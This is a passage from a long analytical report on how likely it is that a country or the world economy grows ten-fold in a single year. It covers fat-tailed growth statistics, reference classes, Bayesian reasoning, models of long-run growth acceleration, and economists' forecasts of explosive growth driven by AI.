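| Power law, exponent 1.5 | 1 in 13,500 | 6.0 | 1.0 |

The four tails give estimates of how likely a ten-fold year is that differ by a factor of more than ten billion, but all four are compatible with never having recorded one. Even with the tail in the last row, the chance of seeing no ten-fold year would be 37 percent.

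The scarcity of doublings is better evidence against very fat tails than the lack of ten-fold years. The search for record years found only one doubling, Equatorial Guinea's in 1997, and none if the IMF's figure is right. The chance of finding at most one would be under 2 percent if the tail exponent were 1.5, but 25 percent if it were 3. However, a search of every country might find another doubling or two.

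Studies of growth rates consistently find that large swings are much more common than a normal distribution (a bell curve) would predict, but their estimates of how much more common vary.

Canning and colleagues took 4,885 observations from an early edition of the Penn World Table and subtracted each country's average growth and each year's worldwide disturbance. An exponential shape fitted what was left far better than a bell curve did. If the two shapes had seemed equally likely beforehand, the odds after seeing the data would be about e^612 to one in favour of the exponential.

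Their standard deviation of about 0.056 implies that the chance of a ten-fold growth year is around 3 in 10^26.

That number is not believable. The same formula gives a rise of 50 percent or more once in 56,000 country-years, so the whole modern record should probably contain none, but it contains at least 11. Small, volatile economies explain part of the gap. The rest comes from extrapolating to extreme years from an exponential curve that fits ordinary booms and recessions well, since those make up nearly all of the data. *Universal features in the growth dynamics of complex organizations*, a companion paper on 152 countries by the same five researchers (Lee, Amaral and colleagues), describes the exponential fit as holding only "for a certain range" of growth rates.

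Fagiolo, Napoletano and Roventini (2008), in *Are output growth-rate distributions fat-tailed?*, studied changes over time within single countries, using quarterly GDP for the United States and monthly industrial production for the United States and twelve other rich countries. They fitted a family of curves with a shape parameter that equals 2 for a bell curve and 1 for the Laplace distribution; lower values mean fatter tails. The estimate was 1.18 for American GDP, and estimates for industrial production in the twelve other countries ranged from 0.81 in Denmark to 1.65 in Canada. American industrial production since 1921 had a much fatter tail, at 0.62.

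They also tried several power-law distributions, which fitted worse in most countries. A separate method using only the largest changes gave power-law exponents between 2.1 and 2.7, but they caution that these are hard to interpret if the tail isn't a power law.

Monthly figures may exaggerate the tails of annual growth. *How Do Output Growth Rate Distributions Look Like?* (2006) found that the tails of American GDP growth became thinner when measured over several quarters instead of one. But the sample has no oil states or countries recovering from civil war, where nearly all the record years happened.

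Lera and Sornette (2017) find fatter tails in *GDP growth rates as confined Lévy flights*. They studied about 200 years of American output per person and estimated a power law with an exponent between 1.5 and 2. They suggest that shocks to individual firms do not average out, because a few large firms supply so many others. The estimate hardly changed when they removed the most extreme years. But those years were the world wars and the Depression, and even during the Second World War, output took three years to double, from 1940 to 1943. Applying their exponent to a rise of 900 percent in one year therefore means extrapolating far beyond the sample.

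*Global evidence on the distribution of GDP growth rates* (Williams, Baek and colleagues, 2017) reports the fattest tail. It finds that a Cauchy distribution, whose tails follow a power law with an exponent of 1, fits GDP growth rates in almost all of 167 countries between 1950 and 2011. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) objects that each country has at most 61 data points, too few to show the shape of a tail.

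The absence of ten-fold years is another reason to doubt the Cauchy result. Suppose, for illustration, that growth is within 2 percentage points of its typical rate in half of all years. A Cauchy distribution would then produce a ten-fold year about once in 360 country-years, or 37 times in the modern record, and the chance of seeing none would be negligible. So although a Cauchy curve may describe the middle of the distribution, it cannot extend to ten-fold growth.

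The most plausible tail is therefore fatter than Canning and colleagues' exponential tail and thinner than a power law with an exponent of 2. That still leaves a very wide range for the chance of a ten-fold year. The tail's shape may also change over time. *The Evolution of the Business Cycles and Growth Rates* finds that tails became fatter during the period it studied, which would make large swings more likely in recent years. Average growth has also risen over the centuries.

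### Which years are comparable

These calculations apply only to years like the ones in the sample. Similarly, a surgeon's 300 successful appendix operations are weak evidence about the risk of a heart transplant. Statisticians call the set of comparable cases a reference class, and the choice of class can change the answer more than the choice of formula does.

The next table applies the exact version of the rule of three, 1 − 0.05^(1/*N*), to several classes. None of them contains a ten-fold year.

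| Reference class | Cases | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| All country-years since 1950 | 13,505 | 0.02% per year |
| Ten economies with record jumps | 530 | 0.6% per year |
| Arrivals of a major new technology (assuming 20) | 20 | 14% per technology |
| New oil booms in Equatorial Guinea, Guyana, Libya and Oman | 4 | 53% per boom |
| Years with a cause never seen before | 0 | 100% |

The narrower classes are more relevant to a country that has just found oil or a world that has just invented something important, but they are much less informative because they contain so few cases. A cause that has never operated before has no past cases, so the limit is 100 percent.

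Anyone can reject a low base rate by claiming that the coming year will be unlike all others. That claim deserves some suspicion, because the record already includes years in which something unprecedented entered the economy. Steam engines, electricity and computers were all new once, and none of them produced a ten-fold rise in output per person in a single year.

A better test is whether the new cause removes whatever held growth back in earlier cases. Oil booms were limited by how fast companies could drill wells and bring in production vessels, and rebounds by how much of a country's equipment and skilled workforce had survived. A cause that only made factories more efficient would still face limits like these, so the past record would be a fair guide to its effects. If the cause let people build nine times an economy's existing capacity within a year, the past record would be nearly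 irrelevant. To tell which case applies, we need to know how the new cause works, and we can't learn that by counting past years.

### How strong the evidence has to be

A low base rate is a starting point, and specific evidence can overcome it. Bayes' rule gives the amount of evidence required. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the event were real, divided by its probability if the event were not. A ratio of 10 means we would see such evidence ten times as often if the event were real.

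| Base rate | Ratio needed for a 50% chance | Ratio needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 13,507 (modern record) | 13,506 | about 122,000 |
| 1 in 2,802 (pre-industrial record) | 2,801 | about 25,000 |
| 1 in 52 (50 effective trials) | 51 | 459 |

Suppose a database shows that a country's output per person rose ten-fold last year. Assume that a real ten-fold year would show up in the database 95 percent of the time, and that errors create a false one in one country-year out of 5,000. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 1/5,000, or 4,750. Starting from the modern base rate, the odds that the jump is real are 4,750 to 13,506, a probability of 26 percent. Even with so few false jumps, this one is more likely to be a mistake than real. The World Bank series behind the record table contains one apparent ten-fold year, Oman's million-fold rise in 1965, and it was a mistake.

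Suppose the country's trading partners separately report a matching surge in purchases from it, and that such reports would be 100 times as likely if the jump were real as if it were not. The probability that the jump is real then rises to 97 percent. This calculation requires the second piece of evidence to be independent of the first, so finding the jump in another database built on the same national accounts would add almost nothing.

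No evidence can raise a starting probability of exactly zero, because zero multiplied by any ratio is still zero. This is a good reason not to treat "never recorded" as "impossible", and a serious drawback of any formula that gives an event zero probability because it has never been recorded.

Strong evidence of this kind can be fairly ordinary. Output per person very rarely rises by more than 40 percent in a year. But by the end of 2019 Guyana had a small economy, a very large oil field and a production vessel that had just started pumping. Extremely few countries about to have an ordinary year are in that position, and in 2020 Guyana's output per person rose by 44 percent.

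## Long-run changes in the growth rate itself

A count of past years is a fair guide to future growth only if the distribution of growth rates stays the same, and over the very long run it has changed. World output has never come close to multiplying by ten in a year, but its growth rate has risen about 18-fold, from 0.19 percent a year in 1500–1700 to 3.4 percent in 1973–2019. A forecaster in 1700 with today's estimates of the past would have found no century in which world output grew by even half a percent a year. If they had treated those centuries as a fair sample, they would have ruled out the growth that followed.

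### Doubling times since the foraging era

The table is calculated from the world series in Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. It has separate columns for total output and output per person because the two behaved very differently.

| Period | Growth of world output per year | Doubling time | Growth per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000–10,000 BC | 0.0004% | 200,000 years | 0 (assumed) |
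| 10,000–5000 BC | 0.005% | 15,000 years | about 0 |
| 5000 BC–AD 1 | 0.07% | 950 years | 0.003% |
| 1–1000 | 0.04% | 1,600 years | about 0 |
| 1000–1500 | 0.17% | 420 years | 0.06% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.19% | 370 years | 0.03% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.5% | 130 years | 0.07% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.8% | 82 years | 0.4% |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1% | 33 years | 1.3% |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8% | 39 years | 0.8% |
| 1950–1973 | 4.9% | 14 years | 2.9% |
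| 1973–2019 | 3.4% | 21 years | 1.9% |

Between 10,000 BC and 1700, world output grew about 250-fold. Population grew 150-fold and output per person only 1.6-fold, so nearly all of the early acceleration was in population. Output per person grew by less than 0.1% a year in each of these periods before the nineteenth century.

### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, describes history as a few long periods of steady growth, each far faster than the one before. He combines an old mode with output *x* and a new mode with output *y* using the formula

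(*x*^*c* + *y*^*c*)^(1/*c*)

When *c* is 1, this is a simple sum. A larger *c* makes the switch to the new mode sharper, and a *c* close to zero makes it very gradual. A version revised in 2000 gives these estimates:

| Mode | Doubling time | Year it overtook the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson then asks what would happen if another mode arrived and sped up growth as much as earlier ones did. World output would then double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In the abstract of a later version of the paper, Hanson puts the doubling time in days. Output that doubles about every three and a half months grows ten-fold in a year, so growth in such a mode would easily exceed that rate.

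The prediction depends heavily on the choice of formula. A simple sum of four modes fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent instead of 1.7, but gives an industrial doubling time of 15 years. The next doubling time could then be from 0.05 to 4 years. At 0.05 years output would grow a million-fold in a year, while at 4 years it would grow by 19 percent.

Hanson's preferred formula has also predicted growth poorly since he published it. It implies growth of about 5.5 percent a year in 2020, when industry was due to overtake the older mode. Actual growth in 2000–2019 was 3.7 percent, or about 4.4 percent after adding the allowance for new kinds of goods that his data include. If industry had lasted for as many doublings as the earlier modes, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Two or three transitions are very few to extrapolate from, though they do show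 that growth can speed up a hundred-fold.

### Kremer's model of population and ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, offers population growth as a reason for the acceleration. A larger population has more potential inventors, and an invention costs the same to make however many people use it, so technology should improve faster as population grows.

In the simplest version, output depends on technology *A* and population *p*, with a fixed amount of land:

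*Y* = *Ap*^*α*

Here *α* is less than one, because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the last. If everyone has the same chance of inventing something, technology grows at a rate proportional to population, *gp*, where *g* is research productivity per person. Kremer then adds Malthus's assumption that population grows until income per person is back at a fixed level. Population must therefore grow 1/(1 − *α*) times as fast as technology:

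growth rate of population = *gp* / (1 − *α*)

The prediction that doubling the population doubles its growth rate fits surprisingly well over long periods. In Kremer's data, the world had 4 million people in 10,000 BC, and the population was growing by 0.0045 percent a year. By 1960 there were 3 billion people, and the population was growing by 2 percent a year. The population had multiplied by about 750 and its growth rate by about 450.

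Kremer also finds that, among regions with no contact with each other, those that started with more people had faster growth in technology and population. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on the shape of a single worldwide data series.

The model explains accelerating total output, but in its simple version income per person stays constant because population growth absorbs every improvement. In a more realistic version, population takes time to catch up, so incomes gradually rise. If richer people choose to have fewer children, population growth eventually slows, as it has since the 1960s.

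### Roodman's model and the date of infinity

Roodman, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, starts from a general equation for accelerating growth, which can be written as

d*Y*/d*t* = *aY*^(1+*b*)

The left side is the amount by which output rises per year. Dividing by *Y* gives the growth rate, *aY*^*b*. If *b* is zero, the growth rate is constant and output never becomes infinite. If *b* is above zero, every doubling of output raises the growth rate by the same factor, so each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite time. Output that starts at *Y*₀ with growth rate *r* becomes infinite after

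1/(*br*) years

Suppose *b* is 1 and growth starts at 2 percent a year. The first doubling takes 25 years, the next 12.5, the next 6.25, and so on, for a total of 50 years.

| Years elapsed | Output | Growth over the following year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2% |
| 25 | 2 | 4% |
| 37.5 | 4 | 9% |
| 45 | 10 | 25% |
| 48 | 25 | 100% |
| 48.9 | 45 | about 900% |
| 50 | infinite | |

This economy would not have a ten-fold year until the last 13 months or so. A long record without one would therefore be almost no evidence of how close one was.

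Earlier researchers had fitted this equation to population. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues used it to predict that the number of people would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Roodman's main addition is random shocks, which hit the economy at every moment and affect all later growth. For example, a plague that delays an invention also delays whatever people would have built on it. The equation then gives a range of possible histories instead of a single path.

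Roodman estimates from data since 10,000 BC that *b* is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling therefore takes about two-thirds as long as the one before. In the fitted model, the median date for infinite output is 2047, and the chance that output never becomes infinite is less than one in 10^69. With other choices of data, the median falls between 2041 and 2073.

That tiny probability assumes the equation is right, and recent growth is a strong reason to doubt it. For 2019, Roodman's estimates imply growth of about 7 percent a year, roughly twice the actual rate. Starting from actual growth and keeping his value of *b* would move the date to the 2070s. His tests show that output grew faster than the model predicts between 1820 and 1913, and has fallen further behind its predictions since 1960. When Roodman uses an older series by the economist Bradford De Long that stops in 2000,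 the median date is earlier, at 2022.

The model works even less well for output per person. In the typical simulated history starting in 10,000 BC, output per person becomes infinite before 6600 BC. Roodman warns that a one-variable model cannot represent the Malthusian link between income and population, which kept incomes low for so long.

He does not expect infinite output either, since the energy reaching the Earth limits production. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than it has looked over the last two centuries, and could collapse as well as speed up. In one of his simulations, production uses up natural resources, and output soars before falling to zero.

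### Ancient data

Much of the evidence for acceleration before 1500 is conjecture. According to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), De Long's series and the Maddison Project appear to be the only serious attempts to estimate world output over the long run. Both rely heavily on older population estimates. De Long notes that nearly all the long-run population estimates he found agree closely, but that they could still be wrong.

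De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C*, had no direct figures for world income before 1820, so he inferred incomes from population growth back to a million BC. He used the relationship from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when each extra percentage point of population growth went with 1,165 dollars more output per person. Roodman instead assumes 400 dollars per person up to 10,000 BC and fills the gaps between Maddison's few early estimates by tying income to population. The estimates differ even in direction. Between AD 1 and 1000, output per person rises from 404 to 494 dollars in De Long's series without the new-goods adjustment, but falls from 467 to 453 in Maddison's.

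Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Roodman, who uses the same figures, tested their effect by multiplying or dividing the oldest values by up to 2.7 and later ones by less. The median date moved by only three or four years. But this test shifts all the ancient figures in the same direction, so it does not show what happens if some are too high and others too low.

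Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, showed in the discussion of Garfinkel's essay how much an error at one date can matter. If the world grew five-fold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have produced 13,000-fold growth, far more than anyone believes, so growth must have sped up. But if the estimate for AD 1 is too low and the world only doubled between then and 1500, that rate implies 100-fold growth over the 10,000 years before AD 1. Roodman's series shows 49-fold growth for that period, so most of the apparent acceleration within the farming era could come from one bad estimate.

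Modern growth is so much faster than growth before 1700 that no plausible error in the ancient data could account for the difference.

### Steady acceleration or a single transition

Garfinkel argues that the evidence fits a one-time industrial transition at least as well as a steady acceleration over 10,000 years. In farming societies, energy came from muscle, wood and wind, few people could read, and organised research barely existed. If several of these conditions changed together within a few centuries, growth could have moved to a new level without following any older trend. Such a transition would give us little evidence about whether another is coming.

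He also fitted Kremer's population data up to 1700 and found that *b* could lie between about −0.2 and 0.5. The range includes zero, which would mean steady growth, and comes close to Roodman's 0.55, but it excludes Kremer's value of 1. The data before 1700 can therefore hardly settle the question.

In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman wrote that too much of the argument was about whether *b* equals 1, since any value above zero eventually leads to infinite output. He accepted that growth may have sped up in episodes, and that those episodes may all be in the past. His own model, fitted to data up to 1700, gave only about a 10 percent chance that output would be as high in 1820 as it actually was.

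Christiano objected that the best data, from 1500 on, show a gradual acceleration, which does not fit well with a few modes of steady growth. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting several centuries could have almost any shape. American crops such as maize and potatoes also gave the Old World's population a one-time boost when they arrived after 1500.

Research on productivity gives the episodic view some support. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds that productivity rises by a roughly constant amount each year, not a constant percentage, and that this amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) also finds this pattern of constant gains across countries and periods. While the annual gain stays constant, percentage growth slowly falls, because the same gain is a smaller share of a larger total.

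Garfinkel's case against a precise law of acceleration is convincing, but it does not justify confidence that the growth rate will stay as it is. If the rate has changed in episodes whose causes historians still dispute, nobody can rule out another episode.

### Why growth stopped accelerating

In the richest economies, the growth rate of output per person has barely changed in 150 years. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, puts it at about 2 percent a year over that period. Roodman calculates an average of 1.7 percent a year for the United States since 1820. If growth sped up as economies got larger, the rate should have risen a lot over that time.

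The most likely reason is that the feedback in Kremer's model stopped working when more output no longer led to more people. For most of history, better technology fed more people, who produced more ideas. In the late nineteenth century, families in the richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose, and the rest of the world followed. The average number of births per woman worldwide fell from 4.97 in 1950–55 to 2.47 in 2015–20.

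Roodman finds the steadiness of growth harder to explain than the earlier acceleration. Standard growth models produce constant growth mainly because economists assume that technology or population grows at a constant rate. In the United States, population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, but growth in output per person did not fall with it, so steady population growth, the natural explanation, does not fit. He therefore thinks the steady period could be temporary.

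That is possible, but the case for extending the old trend is weaker now that population no longer responds to output as it once did. The value of *b* comes mostly from millennia in which it did respond, so there is little reason to expect the same value today. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* adds that machines able to replace human labour could remove the limit that birth rates set.

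If total output accelerated again, most of the gain would now be in output per person. World population growth peaked at about 2 percent a year, so it could account for only a small part of output growth of 30 percent a year or more.

### How quickly past transitions arrived

Hanson's estimates imply that during the change from foraging to farming, the growth rate took about 2,400 years to go from a tenth to nine-tenths of the way to its new level. For the change to industry, the same calculation gives about 430 years. Hanson calls the farming transition sharp and the industrial one gradual, but the industrial transition was faster in calendar time and gradual only relative to how quickly an industrial economy can double.

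Neither transition would have caused a visible jump in world output in any single year. World growth rose from 0.8 percent a year in 1820–1870 to 2.1 percent in 1870–1913, an increase of less than 0.3 percentage points per decade. In Britain, where industry began, average growth in output per person rose by a similar amount between the two halves of the eighteenth century, a change small enough that a bad harvest would have hidden it.

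The acceleration after 1950 was quicker, and people noticed it within a decade or two, but some of it was recovery from depression and war. In Roodman's annual figures since 1950, world output grew fastest in 1964, by 7.3 percent, or 5.2 percent per person. The fastest ten years of growth were 1963 to 1973, when total output rose by 69 percent. The world growth rate could therefore rise more than ten-fold over three centuries without output growing by 10 percent in any single year.

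A future transition could be faster. If a new sector grows much faster than the rest of the economy, it needs between six and seven doublings to go from 1 percent of output to half. That takes 6,000 years if the sector doubles as slowly as farming did, a century if it doubles every 15 years, and three months if it doubles every two weeks, which is Hanson's figure.

A new growth mode may still be noticeable while it is a small part of the economy. Hanson points out that the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world output took roughly a century to double. World output did not grow as fast as the number of journals until after 1950, so people watching the journals would have had about two centuries of warning. If a sector doubled every two weeks, they would have a few months of warning at most.

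## Judging forecasts of sudden growth from AI

Published forecasts of AI's effect on growth range from adding less than a fifth of a percentage point a year to several doublings of output a year. Only the top of this range comes near a ten-fold year. By "explosive" growth, forecasters usually mean 30 percent a year. That is slightly slower than Guyana's average growth since 2019, but about four times the world economy's growth in its best year since 1950.

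### The forecasts in order of size

The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise US output by less than 2 percent in total over ten years, according to *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025). Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula and got a much higher figure. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* attributes the difference to their inputs. The formula roughly multiplies the share of work that AI affects by the cost it saves on that work. It suits small changes and ignores any feedback in which higher output leads to more AI, so it could hardly produce explosive growth whatever the inputs.

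*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* gives another reason why forecasts differ. AI researchers mostly expect artificial general intelligence, while economists mostly don't. The low forecasts are based only on the abilities of models such as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and today's models can do far more.

Moll and Imas (2026) are in the middle of the range. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, they expect very rapid progress in AI but growth of only 4 to 5 percent a year in advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years, and they consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in that period. Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, has suggested that AI could bring growth of 10 to 15 percent. Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, advises people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas read this as growth of 100 percent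 a year, which may be too literal, since two doublings in a decade would require only 15 percent a year.

The 30 percent threshold comes from Davidson. His colleague at Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra, had defined "transformative" AI as AI that makes world output grow by 20 to 30 percent a year, about ten times the current rate. She put the chance of such AI arriving by 2100 at about 80 percent. Davidson asked whether economics gave good reason to dismiss that estimate and concluded that it did not. The threshold is therefore a round number for "ten times as fast as now", not the result of a growth model.

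Of these forecasts, only Leopold Aschenbrenner's "multiple doublings a year" could include a ten-fold year. A ten-fold rise takes about 3.3 doublings, so three in a year would not be enough.

| Growth per year | Years to multiply output by ten | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5% | 47–59 | The world economy in 1950–1973 |
| 10–15% | 16–24 | China's and South Korea's best years |
| 30% | 8.8 | Guyana since 2019 |
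| 100% | 3.3 | Equatorial Guinea in 1997, on the World Bank's figures |
| 300% (two doublings) | 1.7 | None |
| 900% | 1 | None |

The precedents for growth of 30 percent or more are weaker than they look, because Guyana and Equatorial Guinea are tiny countries where foreign companies brought in equipment, money and many of the skilled workers. The world as a whole can't import these and would have to supply them itself.

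*Explosive growth from AI automation*, by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, both then at the research group Epoch AI, defines explosive growth as world output rising to at least 30 percent above its highest level in any earlier year. Rebounds therefore don't count as precedents. Libya's 92 percent rise in 2012 would fail a similar test, because it left output per person slightly below its 2010 level.

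### Why AI might speed up growth

Economies can turn part of their output into more machines, but they stopped turning output into more workers when birth rates fell. AI that could do people's jobs would let them do so again. Companies could spend their profits on chips, run more AI workers on them, produce more and buy more chips.

Erdil and Besiroglu describe such an economy with the equation

*Y* = *AK*^*β*

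where *Y* is output, *A* is technology and *K* is everything the economy can build, including AI workers. If *β* is 1, doubling *K* doubles output. But some of the new AI workers would do research, so technology would improve too. Ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and the best estimate they know of implies that doubling research effort eventually raises technology by only about 25 percent (2^0.32). Even so, doubling everything multiplies output by 2 × 1.25, or 2.5. Each doubling then makes the next one easier to afford, and growth speeds up. This happens whenever *β* is above 0.68.

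Their second argument does without any technological progress. They calculate that output would grow by more than 30 percent a year if

*c* ≤ 150,000 × *s*^(10/7)

Here *c* is the cost in dollars of an AI system that does one person's work, and *s* is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. From the price of AI chips and an estimate of how much computation a human brain does, they put *c* at about 15,000 dollars. The condition then holds if the economy saves 20 percent of its output, a fairly normal rate. If the brain does ten times as much computation as they assume, *c* is 150,000 dollars and the economy would have to save everything it produced. The estimate also leaves out the cost of robots. But they expect the price of computation to halve about every two and a half years, which would bring it down to a sixteenth of its current level in a decade.

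Growth in the same model is proportional to *s* × *c*^(−0.7), so with savings of 20 percent, an AI worker would have to cost about 800 dollars for a ten-fold year. Computation might well get that cheap, but the model also requires the stock of factories, power stations and all other equipment to grow ten-fold in the same year, which is much harder to believe.

### Tasks that stay slow

In *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, a review of Davidson's report, Benjamin Jones argues that growth depends mainly on what an economy is still bad at. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine. Productivity like this made food so cheap that farming fell from about half of the economy to a couple of percent. Similarly, the number of calculations a dollar buys has grown by over 30 percent a year, while overall growth has,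 if anything, slowed. People still pay a lot to cross town or have a broken leg set. Self-driving cars would replace the drivers, but adding more of these cars wouldn't get anyone across town faster.

How much this matters depends on the share of tasks left to humans, *f*, and on how badly a shortage in one task holds up the others. Economists measure the second with a number *ρ*, which is more negative when the bottlenecks are worse. If AI makes all the other tasks practically free, and workers move into the ones that remain, output multiplies by

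*f*^((1 − *ρ*)/*ρ*)

| Tasks left to humans | *ρ* = −0.5 | *ρ* = −1 | *ρ* = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 25% | 64 | 16 | 8 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 32 |

To multiply output by ten over any period, AI would have to take over 54 percent of tasks with the mildest of these bottlenecks and 78 percent with the worst. For output to grow ten-fold in one year, AI would have to take over nearly all of those tasks within that year.

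Jones and Davidson disagree about the size of this effect. Jones calculates that if AI became infinitely productive in half of all tasks, income per person would rise by only 50 percent. Davidson gets a four-fold rise in the same case, with *ρ* at −0.5. Both figures fit the formula above only if displaced workers stay out of the remaining tasks, and Jones's then implies a *ρ* of about −1.7. If the workers do move, output at least doubles however bad the bottlenecks are, because twice as many people work on the remaining tasks. Jones's figure is therefore probably too low for the long run, but it may be more accurate for a single year, when few people could retrain.

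In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate, Clancy and Besiroglu discuss why automation has not already sped up growth. The economist Matt Clancy describes a model in which machines take over 1 percent of research tasks each year, freeing 1 percent of the workers for the rest, while each task gets 1 percent harder. The two effects cancel out, and the economy grows by a steady 2 percent a year, much as the US economy did in the twentieth century. Growth takes off only if automation becomes much faster or covers every task.

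Besiroglu expects AI to make the economy grow faster. Earlier machines each did one narrow job, and factories had to reorganise around them, whereas a general AI system could take on many jobs at once. He points out that the computing power used to train AI had grown 100-million-fold in a decade. Clancy replies that this increase had not made the economy grow faster.

The timing of automation matters as much as its extent. Suppose AI takes over another 1 percent of all tasks each year and *ρ* is −1. Output grows by 2 percent in the first year, but it quadruples in the year when the human share falls from 2 percent to 1 percent. Growth would be fastest at the end because the last human tasks limit total output. The formula is also least reliable at that point, since AI work would no longer be practically free if the whole economy were short of chips and electricity.

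Spreading the change over a long period would avoid explosive growth. A 10,000-fold rise in output over 80 years is growth of 12 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu think full automation would take at most 30 to 40 years once AI begins to affect the economy noticeably. The same rise over that period would mean growth of 26 to 36 percent a year.

### Land, energy and time

Physical limits leave room for only a few ten-fold years. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that built-up areas cover 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and that the sunlight reaching the planet carries about a thousand times the energy people use. If land and energy use grew in proportion to output, an economy growing ten-fold a year would run out of land in less than two years and energy in about three. At 30 percent annual growth, the land would last 16 years.

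They also use history to estimate the risk of a bottleneck. Growth has sped up roughly 30-fold (about one and a half orders of magnitude) since early farming, and one new limit appeared in that time, when population stopped responding to output. From this, the version of Laplace's rule that Erdil developed with Jaime Sevilla gives a 40 percent chance of another limit before growth speeds up ten-fold again. They think the real risk is lower, because existing estimates put *β* well above the 0.68 needed for growth to speed up, and because the switch from human workers to AI could still produce explosive growth for some time even if a bottleneck appeared. The 40 percent estimate is also fragile, since it is based on a single event.

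Investment lags are a more serious obstacle to a ten-fold year. Erdil and Besiroglu note that China has grown by about 10 percent a year for long periods and about 15 percent in its best years, so 30 percent would be only twice the fastest pace on record for a large economy. That is a reasonable argument for 30 percent, but a ten-fold year means growth of 900 percent, or 60 times the record. A new chip factory alone usually takes two years or more to build.

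Research takes time as well. Jones imagines an AI system that needs a bigger particle collider to test its theories and has to wait for people or robots to build one. Clancy adds crops that grow at their own speed, clinical trials, planning permission, professional licences and customers who prefer to deal with a human. He doubts that any one of these would prevent explosive growth, but expects "a billion little bottlenecks" to do so together. Besiroglu answers that a much richer economy could run experiments side by side, for example by launching dozens of rocket designs at once instead of one a year. This would help much less when each experiment depends on the result of the last.

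Governments might also slow AI down. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt they could do so for long, citing England, which banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted exports of machinery during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers got both out anyway, and Parliament gave up in the 1840s. But the bans lasted some sixty years. Even a law that held for only two or three years would make a great deal of difference to whether output can multiply by ten within any one year, though little to whether growth becomes explosive this century. The same is true of the delays that Jones and Clancy describe.

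### The GATE model

Epoch AI built a model called GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) to quantify these arguments. It links spending on chips and AI research to the share of tasks that AI can do, and that share to output. Potlogea and Ho report that world output could grow more than 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks, and more than 30 percent a year once it can do 50 to 70 percent.

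They then made the model more pessimistic. They assumed that AI companies capture only part of the value they create and so invest less, that investors don't know how far automation will go, and that workers who lose their tasks to AI never move to other tasks. With all three changes, the economy still grows 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew in their best years. Growth becomes explosive around the point of full automation.

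Potlogea and Ho accept that some of GATE's results are plainly wrong. The standard version has the world economy growing by 23 percent in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely. It also implies that the world should have invested 25 trillion dollars in AI in 2025, when the largest announced project was worth 500 billion. They aren't sure why the gap is so wide. Investors may be too cautious, or they may know about obstacles the model leaves out, such as the difficulty of building robots and the time businesses take to adopt new tools. Until someone explains the gap, GATE's growth rates are better evidence about what could follow from automation than about when it will happen.

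Even this optimistic model does not reach a ten-fold year. Some AI researchers expect a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve their own software very rapidly without needing more chips. Potlogea and Ho explain that GATE could represent this only by letting the whole economy grow at "absurdly high rates". Their example is more than 1,000 percent a year, compared with 900 percent for a ten-fold year.

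A newer model produces similar results for partial automation. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic's research institute, sets out three paths for the US economy to 2030. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, output grows by 15 percent a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. At that rate, output would take 16 years to grow ten-fold. Anthropic gains from high expectations of AI, yet its institute's extreme case reaches only half the usual threshold for explosive growth.

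### Whether a low base rate settles the question

Electricity, cars, aircraft and computers all changed how people live, while US output per person went on growing at about 2 percent a year. If AI is like them, it is unlikely to cause explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu accept this reasoning for new technologies in general, and would not expect explosive growth even from cheap fusion power. But they think AI that can replace workers is different, because it would let economies build more labour, the one major input they can't build more of now. In almost every standard growth model, that change makes explosive growth a real possibility. If such AI arrives this century, they consider explosive growth about as likely as not, and any estimate below 20 percent unreasonably low.

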